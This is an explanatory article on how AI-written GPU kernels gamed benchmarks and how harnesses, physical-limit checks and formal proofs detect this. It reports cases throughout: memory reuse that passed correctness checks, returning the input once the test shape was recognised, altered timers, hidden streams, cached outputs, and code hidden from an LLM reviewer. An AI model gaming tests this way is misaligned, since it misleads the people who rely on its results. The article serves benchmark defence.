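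The comparison requires a second copy of the answer, which the harness might have saved elsewhere or might recompute. The reference can also leave a spare copy in memory. For example, it might multiply two matrices that have only zeros above the diagonal, then set everything above the diagonal to zero as a precaution. The product already has zeros there, so the intermediate result is also the correct answer. PyTorch can free the intermediate result's memory while the harness still holds the final output.

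Running the candidate before the reference exposes the fault, as main_horse found. Filling the freed memory with meaningless numbers before the candidate starts would also expose it. More random tests would not have helped, because the reference leaves the correct answer for each new input in that memory.

Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, looked at the program itself, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high model found a mistake in its code in 11 seconds. Beyer also pointed out that Sakana's benchmark had timed the program twice with very different results, which should have been a warning. The mistake presumably made the program skip most of its work, which would explain its speed, and the reused memory explains why the checker accepted it.

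Sakana's published results contain other signs of unstable timing. For one task, which combines a three-dimensional convolution with two further steps, Lange and colleagues list a 112-fold speedup after translation but only an 85-fold speedup after optimization. For another, cross-entropy loss, the speedup falls from 9.0-fold to 5.2-fold. The optimization stage starts from the translated version, so its best result should not be slower, and the timings apparently varied from one run to the next.

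METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) described a similar memory fault on February 14, six days before Sakana's announcement. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had inspected its results by hand and removed one that was "way too fast". METR believed `torch.empty` had reused the memory holding the reference implementation's answer. Sakana's report cites this post.

People disagreed about how much blame Sakana deserved. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of shared notes, records some of the Japanese reactions. The researcher Shane Gu criticized the company for making a grand announcement without even intuitive tests. A user called kyo_takano replied to harsher critics that the fault was unintended and could have been detected only afterwards. METR's experience supports Gu's criticism more than this defense. METR also noticed the problem only after the fact,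 but before publishing, because it investigated a result that looked too good.

### Sakana's statement

In its February 22 statement, Sakana thanked main_horse and wrote that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana said it had strengthened its harness and would revise the paper and the results.

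The revised paper also credits main_horse, but it reports the exploit in "a small percentage of cases" without giving a count. Its headline figures are still 186 tasks and a median speedup of 1.52. Lange and colleagues write that they tested their top GPU kernels on a range of inputs and looked for code that exploited the benchmark. Varying the inputs does not catch a kernel that reuses memory from the reference run if the reference always runs first.

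The median may still be roughly right. If the top ten of the 186 successes were false, removing them would move the median by only five places. The largest speedups are much less reliable, because a wrongly accepted kernel that skips most of its work is likely to be among them.

David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, soon said preliminary results suggested gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarizes a Nikkei Asia report. That means programs running 1.1 to 2 times as fast, rather than 10 to 100 times.

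Halfacree adds that Sakana had discarded some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. Halfacree does not say when Sakana discovered this. If it was before the launch, the company knew about this type of fault and failed to remove every instance.

### What remained after Sakana removed flawed tasks

In September 2025, Sakana published a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) first ran a newer version of the system on KernelBench's 200 easier tasks. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 after they excluded tasks they considered compromised.

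They excluded 88 tasks, using criteria inspired by METR's filter. Some had outputs that were always close to zero or barely changed with the input, so a candidate could pass without doing the computation. Others had references that Claude Sonnet 3.7 classified as needlessly slow.

The drop in average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49 does not measure how much the system cheated. Sixty-two of the 88 excluded tasks were excluded only because Claude judged the reference inefficient, and a correct GPU kernel can achieve a real speedup over a slow reference. If both averages are ordinary means, the 88 excluded tasks had an average speedup of about 5.2.

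The list includes most of the tasks that Sakana had highlighted in February for basic and combined operations:

| Task | Speedup reported in February | Fault listed in September |
|---|---|---|
| 3D convolution, group normalization, mean | 85 | Output barely varies |
| Transposed 3D convolution, mean, softmax, tanh | 84 | Output barely varies; slow reference |
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 57 | Slow reference |
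| Matrix multiplication, sum, maximum, pooling | 21 | Slow reference |
| Layer normalization | 7.8 | None |
| Matrix multiplication, dropout, mean, softmax | 7.2 | Output barely varies; slow reference |
| Cosine similarity loss | 7.0 | Output barely varies |
| Cross-entropy loss | 5.2 | None |

Every highlighted speedup above 8x came from a task that Sakana later rejected. The speedups in the table may have been false for other reasons too, because the February harness still had the memory fault.

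Robust-kbench tests each candidate with several sets of starting weights and input shapes, uses more than one timing method, and includes backward passes. On its tasks, the newer system's GPU kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass. Some of these gains depended on the input shape used during the search. Kernels for layer normalization and for a small linear layer lost performance on other shapes, while one for a ResNet block kept its advantage.

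The newer system also has language models read each candidate before running it. Three specialized reviewers look for compilation errors (82% accuracy), bad memory access (80%) and numerical errors (73%), each measured on 30 candidates. An accuracy of 73% would be far too low for a final verdict, but the reviewers only remove likely failures to save time. The system still runs the surviving candidates and compares their output with the reference.

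### Cheating or sound optimization

Lange and colleagues print two programs from this work as examples of cheating. Neither relies on reused memory.

The first program's task is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. If the diagonal entries are 2 and 3, the product is the other matrix with its first row doubled and its second row tripled. The reference performs a full matrix multiplication, mostly multiplying by zero. For a diagonal of length N, this takes N times as many multiplications as scaling the rows. The generated program scales the rows directly and ran 51 times as fast as the reference.

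This optimization is sound and would help anyone who had been using the slow reference. But it is weak evidence that the system can write GPU kernels better than an expert, because a PyTorch user can scale the rows in one short line. Most of the 51-fold gain would probably disappear if the kernel were compared with that line instead.

The printed program has a bug that the shortcut did not cause. The program processes columns in groups of 128. If the width of the matrix is not a multiple of 128, some threads run past the end of a row and write zeros into the start of the next one. KernelBench could not expose this bug because its inputs have only one size per task.

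The other program ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its task begins with an expensive three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over all channels, and adds a constant. It then applies softmax across the channels. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

After the averaging step, only one channel is left, so the formula gives $e^x/e^x=1$ for any finite x. The last two steps apply tanh and multiply by a fixed factor, so every entry of the output is tanh(1), about 0.76, times that factor, whatever the input.

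The generated program writes this constant. It still contains the convolution loops, but it never uses their result, so the compiler can delete them. A reviewer who skimmed the code might take it for a real convolution, although it includes a comment that softmax of a single value is always 1.

The output is correct for every ordinary input, so this isn't a false accept like the 150-fold result. The specification is at fault, since whoever wrote the task presumably wanted a fast convolution and didn't notice that the later steps made the convolution irrelevant. Similarly, Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 correctly answered an easier question than the one people cared about.

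Hari, Balaji and colleagues at NVIDIA discuss a similar KernelBench task in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). The task multiplies matrices, takes the maximum of each row, subtracts the mean, and applies a final function. Each row has only one number left after the maximum is taken, so subtracting the mean gives zero, which the final function leaves unchanged. Language models often used this shortcut and wrote programs that output only zeros. Hari and colleagues concede that one could call this a valid optimization, but they excluded the task because the solution was unintended.

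That is a reasonable policy for a benchmark. An engineer who found such a layer in a real network should remove the convolution and tell the network's designer, who had probably made a mistake. In a benchmark, however, a 124-fold speedup suggests that the system can write fast convolutions, and a program that skips the convolution doesn't show that.

Repairing the diagonal-matrix task with an efficient reference would remove the program's large speedup, but the program would still give the right answer. Repairing the softmax task so that softmax acted on several channels would make the constant output wrong. The program that reused memory gave wrong answers on the original task whenever it ran before the reference, so only its result was false from the start.

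If the average of 3.13 is an ordinary mean that includes both examples, leaving out these two of the 200 tasks would lower it to about 2.3.

### A later review of the archive

In 2026 Hari and colleagues reviewed part of the archive Sakana had released, choosing 59 KernelBench tasks that matter for modern language models. For each task, they used a language model to check the fastest candidate that Sakana had marked correct. If the model flagged the candidate as gaming the benchmark or only calling existing PyTorch functions, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

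Two tasks had no correct candidate in the archive. The review found an acceptable GPU kernel for 52 of the other 57. It found no problems in 28 of these kernels and minor issues, such as a small mathematical approximation, in 24. It accepted no kernel for the remaining five tasks. Hari and colleagues attributed this to gaming in two cases and to candidates that only called PyTorch in three.

The 52 accepted GPU kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13 by Sakana's timings. This is well below the median of 1.52 in Sakana's report, but filtering does not account for the whole difference. Sakana's median omits the tasks on which the system was slower than PyTorch, while Hari and colleagues counted such tasks if the code was acceptable. They also used a different selection of tasks and did not report the speedup on those tasks without the filter.

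The review accepted 52 of 450 candidates and rejected the other 398. Five tasks could account for most of the rejections, because the archive has about 70 supposedly correct candidates per task and the reviewers rejected every one for those five. The rejection rate of nearly 90% therefore does not show that the same share of the whole archive is faulty.

A program that only calls PyTorch functions can also be correct and useful, but it doesn't show that the system can write its own GPU kernels. Sakana's first translation of ResNet-18 would probably fail this filter, because the printed code calls PyTorch's own functions for convolution and normalization.

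Hari and colleagues did not rerun any of Sakana's programs, so the figure of 1.13 still depends on Sakana's measurements. A language model can recognize code that fails to fill its output array, as o3-mini-high apparently did for Beyer, but it cannot correct a bad timing by reading the code.

Hari and colleagues' own experiments show the effect of filtering more clearly. For one agent based on GPT-5.2, the mean speedup was 5.34 before filtering and 2.85 after. They also found that once an agent had gamed a task, its later attempts tended to reuse the exploit. Telling a weaker model not to cheat did not reliably help. In one setup, the number of attempts flagged as gaming rose from 50 to 95 after they added the instruction.

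One of their checks estimates the shortest time the processor could physically need for a task, based on the amount of arithmetic and data involved, and flags any program measured at more than 10% faster than that.

A rough calculation suggests that this check could have exposed a result like Sakana's 150-fold speedup. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices involves about 200 megabytes of input and output. The H100, the processor Sakana used, can move about 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its memory, so reading the inputs and writing the output takes at least 60 microseconds. If PyTorch needs 2 milliseconds, a program 150 times as fast would finish in about 13 microseconds, which is too short to read all the input and write all the output.

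The check does not require knowing which trick a program uses. But in Hari and colleagues' experiments it rarely flagged a program, because most of those that gamed the benchmark were still slower than the physical limit.

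## Narrow tests and slow baselines in KernelBench

Sakana's harness accepted wrong answers because it left correct ones in memory. KernelBench results can also be misleading when the harness works as intended, because the benchmark tests each GPU kernel on a narrow range of inputs and times it against PyTorch code that is often slower than it needs to be.

KernelBench's five random tests catch most accidental errors. But a program that is wrong on a tenth of the random inputs passes all five with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. If a search produces a thousand such programs, the harness will accept about 590 of them, and any that skip work may also be among the fastest. With 44 tests, the chance of passing falls below 1%. However, no number of tests will catch a program that is wrong only on inputs the generator never produces.

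### A 374-fold speedup from returning the input

ReLU, a simple neural network operation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench tests ReLU on a 4,096 × 393,216 array of random numbers between 0 and 1. None of them is negative, so the correct output is identical to the input.

*KernelBench-Verified*, a July 2026 study from Meta and Stanford, found that GPT-5.5 had exploited this. The model's prompt included the code that generates the inputs. Its program checked whether the array had the dimensions used in the task. If so, it returned the input without computing anything. Otherwise, it ran a proper GPU kernel for ReLU. The harness accepted the program and measured a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the study.

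A check against the processor's physical limits would have exposed this. The array holds 1.6 billion numbers, and the study's H200 processor needs at least 2.7 milliseconds to read them and write them back. A real ReLU program could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second, but PyTorch takes several milliseconds.

Testing other array sizes, as robust-kbench does, would not have caught the program, because it computes ReLU correctly at every other size. *KernelBench-Verified* instead keeps the sizes fixed and tests each program on the original inputs, on the same inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on their negatives. The negatives caught the most failures, including the ReLU program. Fixed sizes also allow legitimate tuning. For example, a program written for exactly 64 channels can let the compiler unroll its loop, which helped one of GPT-5.5's programs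 run 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

### Errors within the tolerance

The tolerance must be loose enough to allow for the rounding errors of correct programs. In float32, the standard 32-bit number format, one addition has a relative error of up to about $6\times10^{-8}$. Errors in a long sum partly cancel, so the total error grows roughly with the square root of the number of additions. A million additions give an error of about $6\times10^{-5}$, and later steps can push a correct program's error past 0.0001.

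*KernelBench-Verified* therefore uses a tolerance of 0.001. When the researchers tested the same programs with a tolerance of 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup on the solved tasks rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose because the stricter check mainly rejected programs with long sums, which were typically slower than PyTorch.

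The looser tolerance let through a wrong program for hinge loss, which measures how well predictions match labels of 1 or −1. The task has a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix of predictions and one label for each column. For each entry, the reference multiplies the prediction by the label, subtracts the product from 1, and replaces negative results with zero. It then averages the results. Kimi K2.6's program applied the labels to the rows instead of the columns. With random predictions, this hardly changes the average, because each label still multiplies 32,768 random numbers.

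The mistake could matter a lot with real predictions. If the labels are 1 and −1 and both rows of predictions are (1, −1), every prediction matches its column's label, so the correct loss is 0. The program instead compares the whole first row with 1 and the whole second row with −1, and gets a loss of 1. It still passed the test on all four sets of inputs, and it ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

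The researchers found this error by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the 453 programs that had passed every test and were still faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged six programs, and the researchers judged four of these to be real exploits. The number of wrong programs is probably higher, because Claude alone flagged eight others that, according to the study, use incorrect algebra but stay within the tolerance.

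One of the four supposed exploits, however, looks correct for ordinary inputs. It computes running products of numbers between 0 and 1. After about 150 factors, the product is too small for float32 and becomes 0. The program then stops, because every later product will also be 0 unless a later input is infinite or undefined. The 4.3-fold speedup is less reliable, since it depends on the product reaching zero early.

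### METR's filter and the repairs in KernelBench v0.1

Some KernelBench tasks were poor tests regardless of the inputs. METR re-evaluated the benchmark in early 2025 and removed 43 tasks, according to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the developers' account of their own repairs. METR's criteria covered outputs that were near zero, barely varied, or were uniform along a whole axis, and calculations that reduce to a constant. Sakana later screened for the first two kinds of output. METR's criteria also covered recurrent networks that carried hidden values from one call to the next, which made the correct answer depend on earlier calls.

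The Stanford team replaced a task only if they couldn't repair it. They kept some unusual operations that METR had flagged, because real networks use them. They reordered calculations whose steps cancelled out, such as a softmax after a global average. Recurrent networks now receive their hidden states as explicit inputs.

The team also enlarged many tasks, because dozens took only microseconds on an H100. In tasks that short, the fixed time needed to launch a GPU kernel can hide differences in the computation itself. The ReLU task originally took 0.013 milliseconds. If launching took 0.005 milliseconds of that, a program that did the remaining work twice as fast would appear only 1.4 times as fast. The enlarged task takes 6.97 milliseconds.

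The new version's option to draw inputs from several distributions is off by default. *KernelBench-Verified* appears from its array sizes to have used the enlarged tasks, and it still found three whose output is always zero. One ends by replacing all positive numbers with zero and then all negative ones. GPT-5.5's solutions to all three returned zeros, with measured speedups of 34x, 71x and 235x. The researchers excluded these tasks, leaving 247.

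### Comparison with a faster PyTorch

NVIDIA processors since the A100 have a mode, TF32, that multiplies matrices up to eight times as fast by rounding the inputs to fewer digits. PyTorch users can switch it on with one line of code, but KernelBench times PyTorch with it off. A generated program that only calls NVIDIA's matrix library in this mode can therefore seem much faster than PyTorch, and the added rounding error falls within the benchmark's tolerance.

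*KernelBench-Verified* switched TF32 on for PyTorch and tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model made five separate attempts at every task without feedback, and the fastest correct program counted. With the original tests and baseline, GPT-5.5's programs averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. With the hidden tests and the faster baseline, they averaged 0.88 times, still the best result. In this second setup, no model's programs matched PyTorch's speed on average at any of the benchmark's three difficulty levels.

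Most of this drop came from the baseline. On tasks that chain several operations, often including a matrix multiplication, TF32 alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90.

The hidden tests affected more of the 100 single-operation tasks than TF32 did. On 26 of these tasks, the hidden tests rejected at least one model's program that had passed the original tests, while TF32 had no large effect. On 16 others, only TF32 had a large effect, cutting at least one model's speedup by half or more. Among the 100 chained tasks, the hidden tests alone affected two and TF32 alone affected 32.

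The two causes need different interpretations. The ReLU program gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs. A program whose speedup comes from TF32 may be correct within the tolerance, but a PyTorch user could get much the same speedup by changing one setting. The new baseline also puts programs that keep full float32 precision at a disadvantage, because it compares them with code that uses less precise arithmetic.

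Another experiment avoids this mismatch by using BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the fast matrix hardware by default. GPT-5.5's average was again 0.90 on single operations, but it rose to 1.63 on chained operations and 1.12 on whole networks. These gains come largely from merging steps to reduce memory traffic, as Sakana's system did on ResNet-18. Matrix multiplication is faster in BF16 than in TF32, so the time saved on memory is a larger share of the total. The averages are not fully comparable, because GPT-5.5 solved fewer of the chained tasks in BF16 (84.5%, compared with 99%), even though the tolerance was ten times looser.

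### Evidence of real speedups

The average of 0.88 understates how useful the programs could be, because GPT-5.5's programs were faster than PyTorch on 53% of the tasks and a user can keep PyTorch for the rest. One real gain was an 8.5-fold speedup on GELU. The reference computes GELU in seven steps, each of which reads and writes the whole array, while GPT-5.5's program does it in one pass. However, PyTorch has a built-in GELU function, so some of this gain may reflect how the reference was written.

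*CudaForge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported an average speedup of 1.68 on KernelBench for a system that can run its programs, see the results and try again. One model writes the GPU kernel, and another reads error messages and hardware measurements and suggests a change. *KernelBench-Verified* did not test agents of this kind. The reported speedup comes from the ordinary tests, so it doesn't show how the system would do on the hidden inputs or against PyTorch with TF32.

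A contest at the MLSys 2026 conference gives better evidence that agents can do this work well. Teams submitted 245 entries, which the organizers judged for correctness and speed on operations used to run language models. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that won a category for fully autonomous agents. The team's coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, first wrote a correct version in a simpler language, then translated it into CUDA and used a profiler to find the slow parts. No person wrote or edited any of the code. The team's account doesn't give speedups over existing software, so the result shows only that the agents could beat other entrants.

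### Patches that speed up real software projects

Weak tests are an old problem in code generation. In 2023 the EvalPlus project added many test cases to HumanEval, a popular set of programming exercises, and some programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. KernelBench has the same weakness. *KernelBench-Verified* cites a 2025 survey that found KernelBench's original tests overestimated correctness by 31% on the single-operation tasks.

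Newer benchmarks ask agents to speed up existing software projects without changing what they do. A project's own tests are usually more varied than KernelBench's, but agents still often break something:

- Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, built 102 tasks from optimizations that expert developers had made. Claude 4.0 produced a correct patch, fast or slow, on 70% of the tasks, and o4-mini on 45%. No model matched the expert's speed on even 5%.
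- He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Perf*, used 140 tasks. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 123 patches that could be applied to the code, and 14 of them (11%) failed the correctness tests.
- Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, used 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. The share of patches that failed the libraries' tests ranged from 9% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 45% for GPT-5 mini.
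- *SWE-Opt* (2026) found that agents' patches were correct up to 94.1% of the time, compared with at most 79.4% when models had a single attempt. The agents did not make similar progress on speed.

These figures include patches that made the code slower, so they don't give the failure rate for faster patches alone. They also include only the failures that tests caught, and false accepts are harder to measure.

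Ma and colleagues describe two such patches. In one, an agent made a data-processing function return its input table unchanged, much like the ReLU program. In the other, an agent replaced a standard NumPy function for the whole program. Both changes worked for the task's timing script but would break other code. Agents can tailor patches this way because they see the timing script. SWE-Perf specifies which functions to speed up but withholds the tests, partly so that agents can't cut the code down to what the tests use. GSO also uses hidden tests, but SWE-fficiency does not, according to *PerfAgent* (2026).

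A correct patch may also bring no benefit. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 65 Java tasks in which about a third of the plausible patches gave no measurable speedup.

### Proving that a GPU kernel matches its reference

Proof is an alternative to testing on sampled inputs. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta is sound, meaning it never approves two programs that differ under its rules. For a certain class of programs it is also complete, meaning it can confirm every equivalent pair.

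In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) go further by using Lean to prove that a GPU kernel matches a PyTorch program. Matching means that, for every permitted input, the kernel finishes without a fault and leaves the PyTorch program's answer in the right part of memory. The ReLU program would fail because a single negative number is a counterexample.

People write a model of the processor in Lean before the search begins, and a fixed translator converts each GPU kernel into that model. Agents then write the proof in three stages, and Lean checks each stage.

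1. The proof shows that the GPU kernel has no data races. In a data race, one thread writes to a memory cell while another reads or writes it, and nothing fixes the order.
2. An agent divides the program into segments and proves that the segmented version does the same thing as the original.
3. An agent proves that the segments together compute what the PyTorch program computes.

The first stage catches errors that tests can easily miss even on the right inputs. A GPU kernel with a data race may give the correct answer in every test because the threads happen to run in an order that doesn't trigger the error.

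GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 single-operation GPU kernels correct in PTX, a low-level NVIDIA language, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five of the more complex ones. LARK also rejected all 42 programs in which the researchers had planted an error.

The researchers then tried LARK on ten GPU kernels from public projects, including vLLM and SGLang, which run language models. LARK verified nine and rejected the tenth for a data race. The race was harmless because the kernel discards the value it reads, but LARK rejects every race to be safe. The researchers had to adapt the kernels first, so the theorems are about the adapted versions. Nine of the ten adaptations slightly changed the kernel's meaning, for example by reading a 64-bit index as 32 bits.

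LARK's trusted base still includes parts checked by tests rather than proofs. The researchers compared the model of each processor operation with real hardware on random inputs. An agent wrote the Lean version of each PyTorch program, and tests support its accuracy. People can review these parts in advance, and a search for faster GPU kernels cannot change them. The processor model also assumes unlimited memory, so the theorem doesn't rule out writes outside the arrays a program is supposed to use.

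Proving every candidate correct in a large search takes too much computation. Opus 5.5 processed an average of 107 million input tokens (pieces of text) for each of its five proofs. Testing candidates during the search and then proving the best one correct would be more practical.

### The difficulty with rounding

LARK's theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but processors round numbers. In float32, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the next larger number in the format is 8 higher. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, even though both equal 1 in exact arithmetic.

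This matters for a common way of computing variance, which subtracts the square of the average from the average of the squares. The variance of 10,000 and 10,002 is 1, but in float32 both terms of the formula round to 100,020,000, so the result is 0. A safer method first finds the average and then averages the squared distances from it.

*KernelBench-Verified* examined a GPU kernel in which GPT-5.5 used the risky variance formula. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large. A proof in exact arithmetic could certify this kernel, because both ways of computing the variance give the same result without rounding. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about rounding and check it with an ordinary test, which could still miss this error if its inputs covered too narrow a range.

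Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, instead prove that programs agree in float32 itself. With Claude Opus 5, their system proved that the GPU kernel matched the reference on all 30 KernelBench tasks they tried, and on 22 it also proved that the kernel was free of data races and unsafe memory access. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it proved both on 11 tasks.

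The stricter standard exposed differences that a proof over exact numbers would miss. Float32 has both a positive and a negative zero, and one of Opus 5's ReLU programs returned negative zero where the reference returned positive zero, though this rarely matters. A more serious difference involved NaN, the value that marks an undefined result. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the reference passes it on. Ignoring NaN can hide a failure earlier in the calculation.

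Functions such as the exponential are harder because their rounding varies between implementations. Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function that is the same in both programs. Their proof holds whatever the function does, but it applies to the running code only if PyTorch and the GPU kernel use the same implementation.

Exact agreement in float32 is also too strict for much real optimization. A fast GPU kernel often splits a long sum among many threads, which changes the order of the additions. Browne and colleagues, who were not trying to produce fast programs, make the order part of the specification, so a program that adds in a different order would generally fail even if it were more accurate.

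The most useful theorem about optimized code would bound the rounding error for every input in a stated range, but neither project proves one.

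## Timing exploits in GPU kernel benchmarks and contests

A proof that a GPU kernel is correct doesn't cover its speed, which a timer in the harness measures. A program can give only correct answers and still show a false speedup by doing work while the timer is off or by changing the timer's reading.

Graphics processors are awkward to time because the main program adds operations to a queue and carries on without waiting for the results. Harnesses therefore usually put one marker in the queue before the candidate's operations and another after them, and the processor records when it reaches each one. The measurement covers only what happens between the markers.

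In March 2026 NVIDIA released a benchmark of 235 optimization tasks, taken from 124 AI models, for its B200 processor. To set a demanding baseline for each task, the team had its own AI agents speed up the PyTorch code. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026) reports that the team rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%, for exploiting the harness.

### The 589 rejected submissions

| Type | Rejected | What the program does | Main defence |
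|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | Computes with 16-bit numbers where the task calls for 32-bit ones, then converts the result | Tighter tolerances |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | Replaces the function that reports the elapsed time | Confirm before and after each run that the function is the original |
| Work on another stream | 100 | Computes in a second queue, which the markers don't cover | Ban extra queues and wait for all work to finish |
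| Cached outputs | 67 | Saves the answer during the correctness check and returns it during timing | Copy the inputs to new memory addresses before each run |

The remaining 29 used rarer tricks, such as moving work to extra threads or skipping the computation after the first correct answer.

Using lower precision is the most common type and the least clear case of cheating, because the program still does the work. Lin and colleagues allow it if the program keeps the required input and output formats and meets a tight tolerance. Without this group, they would have rejected about 8% of submissions.

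Altering the timer takes little skill because Python lets a running program replace almost any function, including the one a harness uses to read the clock. A slow program can therefore report any runtime. The harness can block the simplest version of this exploit by checking that the function hasn't changed, but it is safer to run the timer in a separate process, which the program can't reach.

A stream is a queue of operations, and a GPU can work on several streams at once. If a program puts its computation in a second stream, the two timing markers in the first stream capture almost none of it. The output can still pass because the computation may finish before the checker reads the result.

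One case involved a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay with little overhead. A library put its operations in a stream that the recording didn't cover. On the first pass, the operations ran and filled the output array with the correct answer. The harness timed the replays, which did nothing and left that answer in the array. A programmer could do this by accident, and a search that keeps its fastest candidates would keep the program whether or not it was deliberate.

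Programs that cached their outputs often identified an input by its memory address, so the harness now shifts every address by 256 bytes between runs. Another exploit returned an object that looked like an array of numbers but postponed the computation until the checker compared it with the reference, after the timer had stopped. The harness now accepts only ordinary PyTorch arrays.

Before each submission runs, a language model also checks it for tricks that fixed rules miss. Some submissions evaded this kind of review by storing compiled machine code as a long text string. People therefore inspect any program that might become a new baseline.

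### What the defences cost

Some of these defences also rule out legitimate techniques. For example, SOL-ExecBench forbids running operations in separate streams, which can save time when a program has two small, independent operations. Lin and colleagues concede that contestants may therefore be unable to reproduce the baselines they have to beat, but argue that the large operations in language models gain little from extra streams.

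The harness also relies on PyTorch's memory manager, which keeps freed memory reserved for PyTorch. This can put programs that don't use PyTorch at a disadvantage on tasks that fill more than half of the processor's memory. Before every timed run, the harness clears the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recent data. In a real network, the previous operation has often just written its output to the cache, so some programs would run faster in use than in the benchmark.

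*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, also guards against cached outputs, altered timers and work done outside the timed window. It publishes the principles of its defences but not the details of what triggers them. Withholding these details makes the checks harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to assess.

### A lower limit on running time

A simple formula gives the kind of physical limit that Hari and colleagues used to flag impossible speedups. Suppose a task needs $F$ arithmetic operations and has to move $D$ bytes to and from the processor's main memory. If the processor can do at most $P$ operations and move at most $B$ bytes per second, the arithmetic takes at least $F/P$ seconds and the data movement at least $D/B$. The processor can do both at once, so the running time $T$ satisfies

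$$T\ge\max\left(\frac{F}{P},\frac{D}{B}\right).$$

Take the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100. Each of the 4,096² entries in the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, which makes

$$F=2\times4096^3\approx1.37\times10^{11}$$

operations. The H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.139 milliseconds. Moving the data takes only 0.030 milliseconds, half as long as for the 32-bit matrices in the Sakana example. The limit is the larger figure, 0.139 milliseconds, and a harness that reports 0.05 has made a mistake somewhere.

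The limit depends on the number format. In TF32, the faster mode for 32-bit matrices, the H100's peak speed is half its 16-bit peak, so the limit is about 0.28 milliseconds. A program that multiplies the same matrices in 0.2 milliseconds has probably switched to 16-bit numbers.

The calculation also assumes ordinary matrix multiplication. One round of Strassen's algorithm saves an eighth of the multiplications, which would lower the 16-bit limit to about 0.122 milliseconds before counting the extra additions. A sensible check therefore leaves a margin, like the 10% that Hari and colleagues allowed.

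A tool called SOLAR derives such limits automatically from PyTorch code, and SOL-ExecBench builds its score on them. With $T_b$ for the baseline's time, $T_k$ for the candidate's and $T_{\min}$ for the limit, the score is

$$S=\frac{T_b-T_{\min}}{(T_k-T_{\min})+(T_b-T_{\min})}.$$

A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a candidate that takes 75 scores 0.67. When a benchmark averages ordinary speedups, a single false speedup of 1,000x can dominate the average. With this score, a false result can add at most 0.5 for a program that actually matches the baseline, and a time below the limit prompts an audit.

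The check misses any exploit whose runtime stays above the limit, and PyTorch's own runtimes are on average far above it. According to *SOLAR* (2026), PyTorch takes on average 4.3 times as long as the limit on KernelBench's single operations, 21.6 times as long on chained operations and 54.6 times as long on whole networks. On a typical chained task, a program could therefore fake a 20-fold speedup without being flagged. Consistent with this, Hari and colleagues' check rarely flagged the programs that gamed the benchmark.

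The limit can also be too high, because SOLAR uses only the shapes of the arrays, not the numbers in them. If one of the two matrices above were diagonal, a program could scale the rows of the other. Reading one matrix and writing one would take about 0.02 milliseconds, a seventh of the supposed limit, and the program would get the right answer without faking its speed. A time below the limit is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but the fault may be in the task.

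### The benchmark's leading entry

On November 11, 2026, a system from Amazon ranked first on three of SOL-ExecBench's four boards. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes how the system ran over a thousand sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 at once and archived every correct GPU kernel. On the 209 tasks of those boards, its kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as the baseline.

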